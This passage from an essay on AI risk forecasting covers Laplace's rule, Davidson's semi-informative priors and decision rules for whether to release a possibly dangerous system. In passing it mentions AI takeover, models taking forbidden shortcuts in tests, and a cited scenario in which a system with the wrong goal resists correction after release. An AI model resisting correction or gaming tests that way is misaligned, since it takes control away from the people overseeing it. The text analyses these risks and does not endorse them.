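Both people apply the same rule correctly to the same history, but they disagree about which past years resemble the coming one, and that is a dispute about an analogy. When the record is short, the result also depends on the unit of time. With no record at all, the rule gives a 50 per cent chance of success in the first year if we count in years, and 12/13, or 92 per cent, if we count in months.

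No sensible person in 1956 would have given general AI an even chance within a year. Tom Davidson addressed this in a 2021 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, using what he called semi-informative priors. His version lets the forecaster choose the chance of success in the first year. If that chance is 1/N, the chance after n failures is 1 ÷ (N + n), and Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. Davidson's central choice for N was 300, within a range from 100 to 1,000:

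| Chance in the first year | Next year, after 70 failures | Next year, after 10 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1.4% | 8.3% |
| 1/100 | 0.59% | 0.91% |
| 1/300 | 0.27% | 0.32% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.09% | 0.10% |

The estimate now depends heavily on the choice of N and only slightly on the starting date. Davidson chose his range by asking how often other ambitious research efforts had succeeded, including attempts to prove famous mathematical conjectures. He also tried counting researchers' work and computing power instead of years, which gave higher estimates. His method still relies on a comparison, but it is an improvement because he states the comparison openly, so critics can examine it.

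These rules have almost no data to use in forecasting a takeover by advanced AI. No system able to take over has existed, so n is 0 and the formula just returns the chance the forecaster put in. The rules work much better when trials are numerous and alike. If a new model took no forbidden shortcuts in 1,680 test runs, Laplace's rule would give a chance of about 0.06 per cent that it would take one in the next run of the same kind. That estimate is sensible for another test, but not for a situation in which the model could seize power.

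### Choosing under ignorance

People who can't agree on a probability may still be able to agree on what to do. Take a developer that has finished a powerful system and doesn't know whether it is dangerous. It can release the system now, spend a year on tests that would reveal any danger, or never release it. The table gives invented values for each result:

| | System is safe | System is dangerous | System is safe, and could have stopped a disaster that strikes this year |
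|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | +10 | −100 | +10 |
| Test for a year, then decide | +8 | −2 | −100 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 | −100 |

The first comparison leaves out the last column. Maximin, a rule for choosing without probabilities, picks the option whose worst result is least bad. Here that is never releasing the system, whose worst result is 0. Another rule, minimax regret, compares each result with the best one available in the same situation and picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. The largest shortfalls are 100 for releasing now, 2 for testing and 10 for never releasing, so this rule picks testing.

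The last column changes both answers. Every option now has a worst result of −100, so maximin can't separate them. The largest shortfalls become 100 for releasing now and 110 for each other option, so immediate release is best under minimax regret. The usual objection to precaution is that people can urge it on both sides, here to guard against a dangerous system or against a pandemic that the system might have stopped. Neither rule determines which situations belong in the table, although the result depends on that choice. Adding every imaginable disaster would make both rules useless.

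Rough probabilities do better. If p is the chance that the system is dangerous and r is the chance of the disaster in the last column, testing has a higher expected value than immediate release when p is greater than 0.02 + 1.08r. If we ignore the disaster, testing is better whenever p is above 2 per cent. If the disaster has a 5 per cent chance, the threshold rises to 7.4 per cent. Someone who puts p at 10 per cent and someone who puts it at 50 per cent would then agree to test. Many disputes about the exact probability therefore don't affect the decision, but the parties must still judge which side of the threshold it falls on.

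Waiting is valuable only if people learn something from it. Bostrom gives the standard definition of the value of information, which is the expected value of the best decision made with it minus that of the best decision made without it. If the chance of danger is 10 per cent and we ignore the disaster, immediate release has an expected value of −1, so without a test the developer should never release the system and gets 0. A free and perfect test would let the developer release the system in the 90 per cent of cases where it is safe, for an expected value of 9. The information is therefore worth 9, and since the delay loses 2, the year of testing is worth 7. Information that couldn't change any decision is worth nothing, so a year's pause with no useful tests would only reduce expected value by 2.

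Uncertainty about the future is also a reason to prefer steps that people can undo. This resembles Gallow's third bias, since someone who doesn't know what they will want or learn later often does well to keep their choices open. But releasing an AI system may be harder to undo than it looks. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which people discover that a system has the wrong goal only once they are using it, and by then the system has a reason to resist correction. A developer that plans to release a system and withdraw it if necessary needs evidence that withdrawal will still be possible.

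### What someone could believe and do on these grounds

Anyone who held strictly to the strong objection would also have to give up the experiments and trends, since present AI systems are precedents. They would be left with the conditional claim about goals and the rules for choosing, but nothing to indicate what goals a system is likely to have or what values belong in the table.

Someone who allows evidence from present AI can believe much more. For example, developers would be unwise to assume that agents will stop taking forbidden shortcuts as they improve, or that a future system will allow itself to be shut down just because nobody gave it the goal of surviving. But none of these methods gives a well-supported probability that AI will disempower humanity, or shows that developers will fail to prevent it.

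Some actions make sense even without precedents. Developers can run tests whose results could change their plans, keep the means of switching a system off outside its control, and start with a limited release that they can reverse. These steps are a small burden compared with the losses they might prevent, and they are useful whether the danger turns out to be large or small. A permanent ban on advanced AI, or a decision to build it as fast as possible, is much harder to justify on these grounds, because both are difficult to undo and choosing between them requires judging which dangers are greater.
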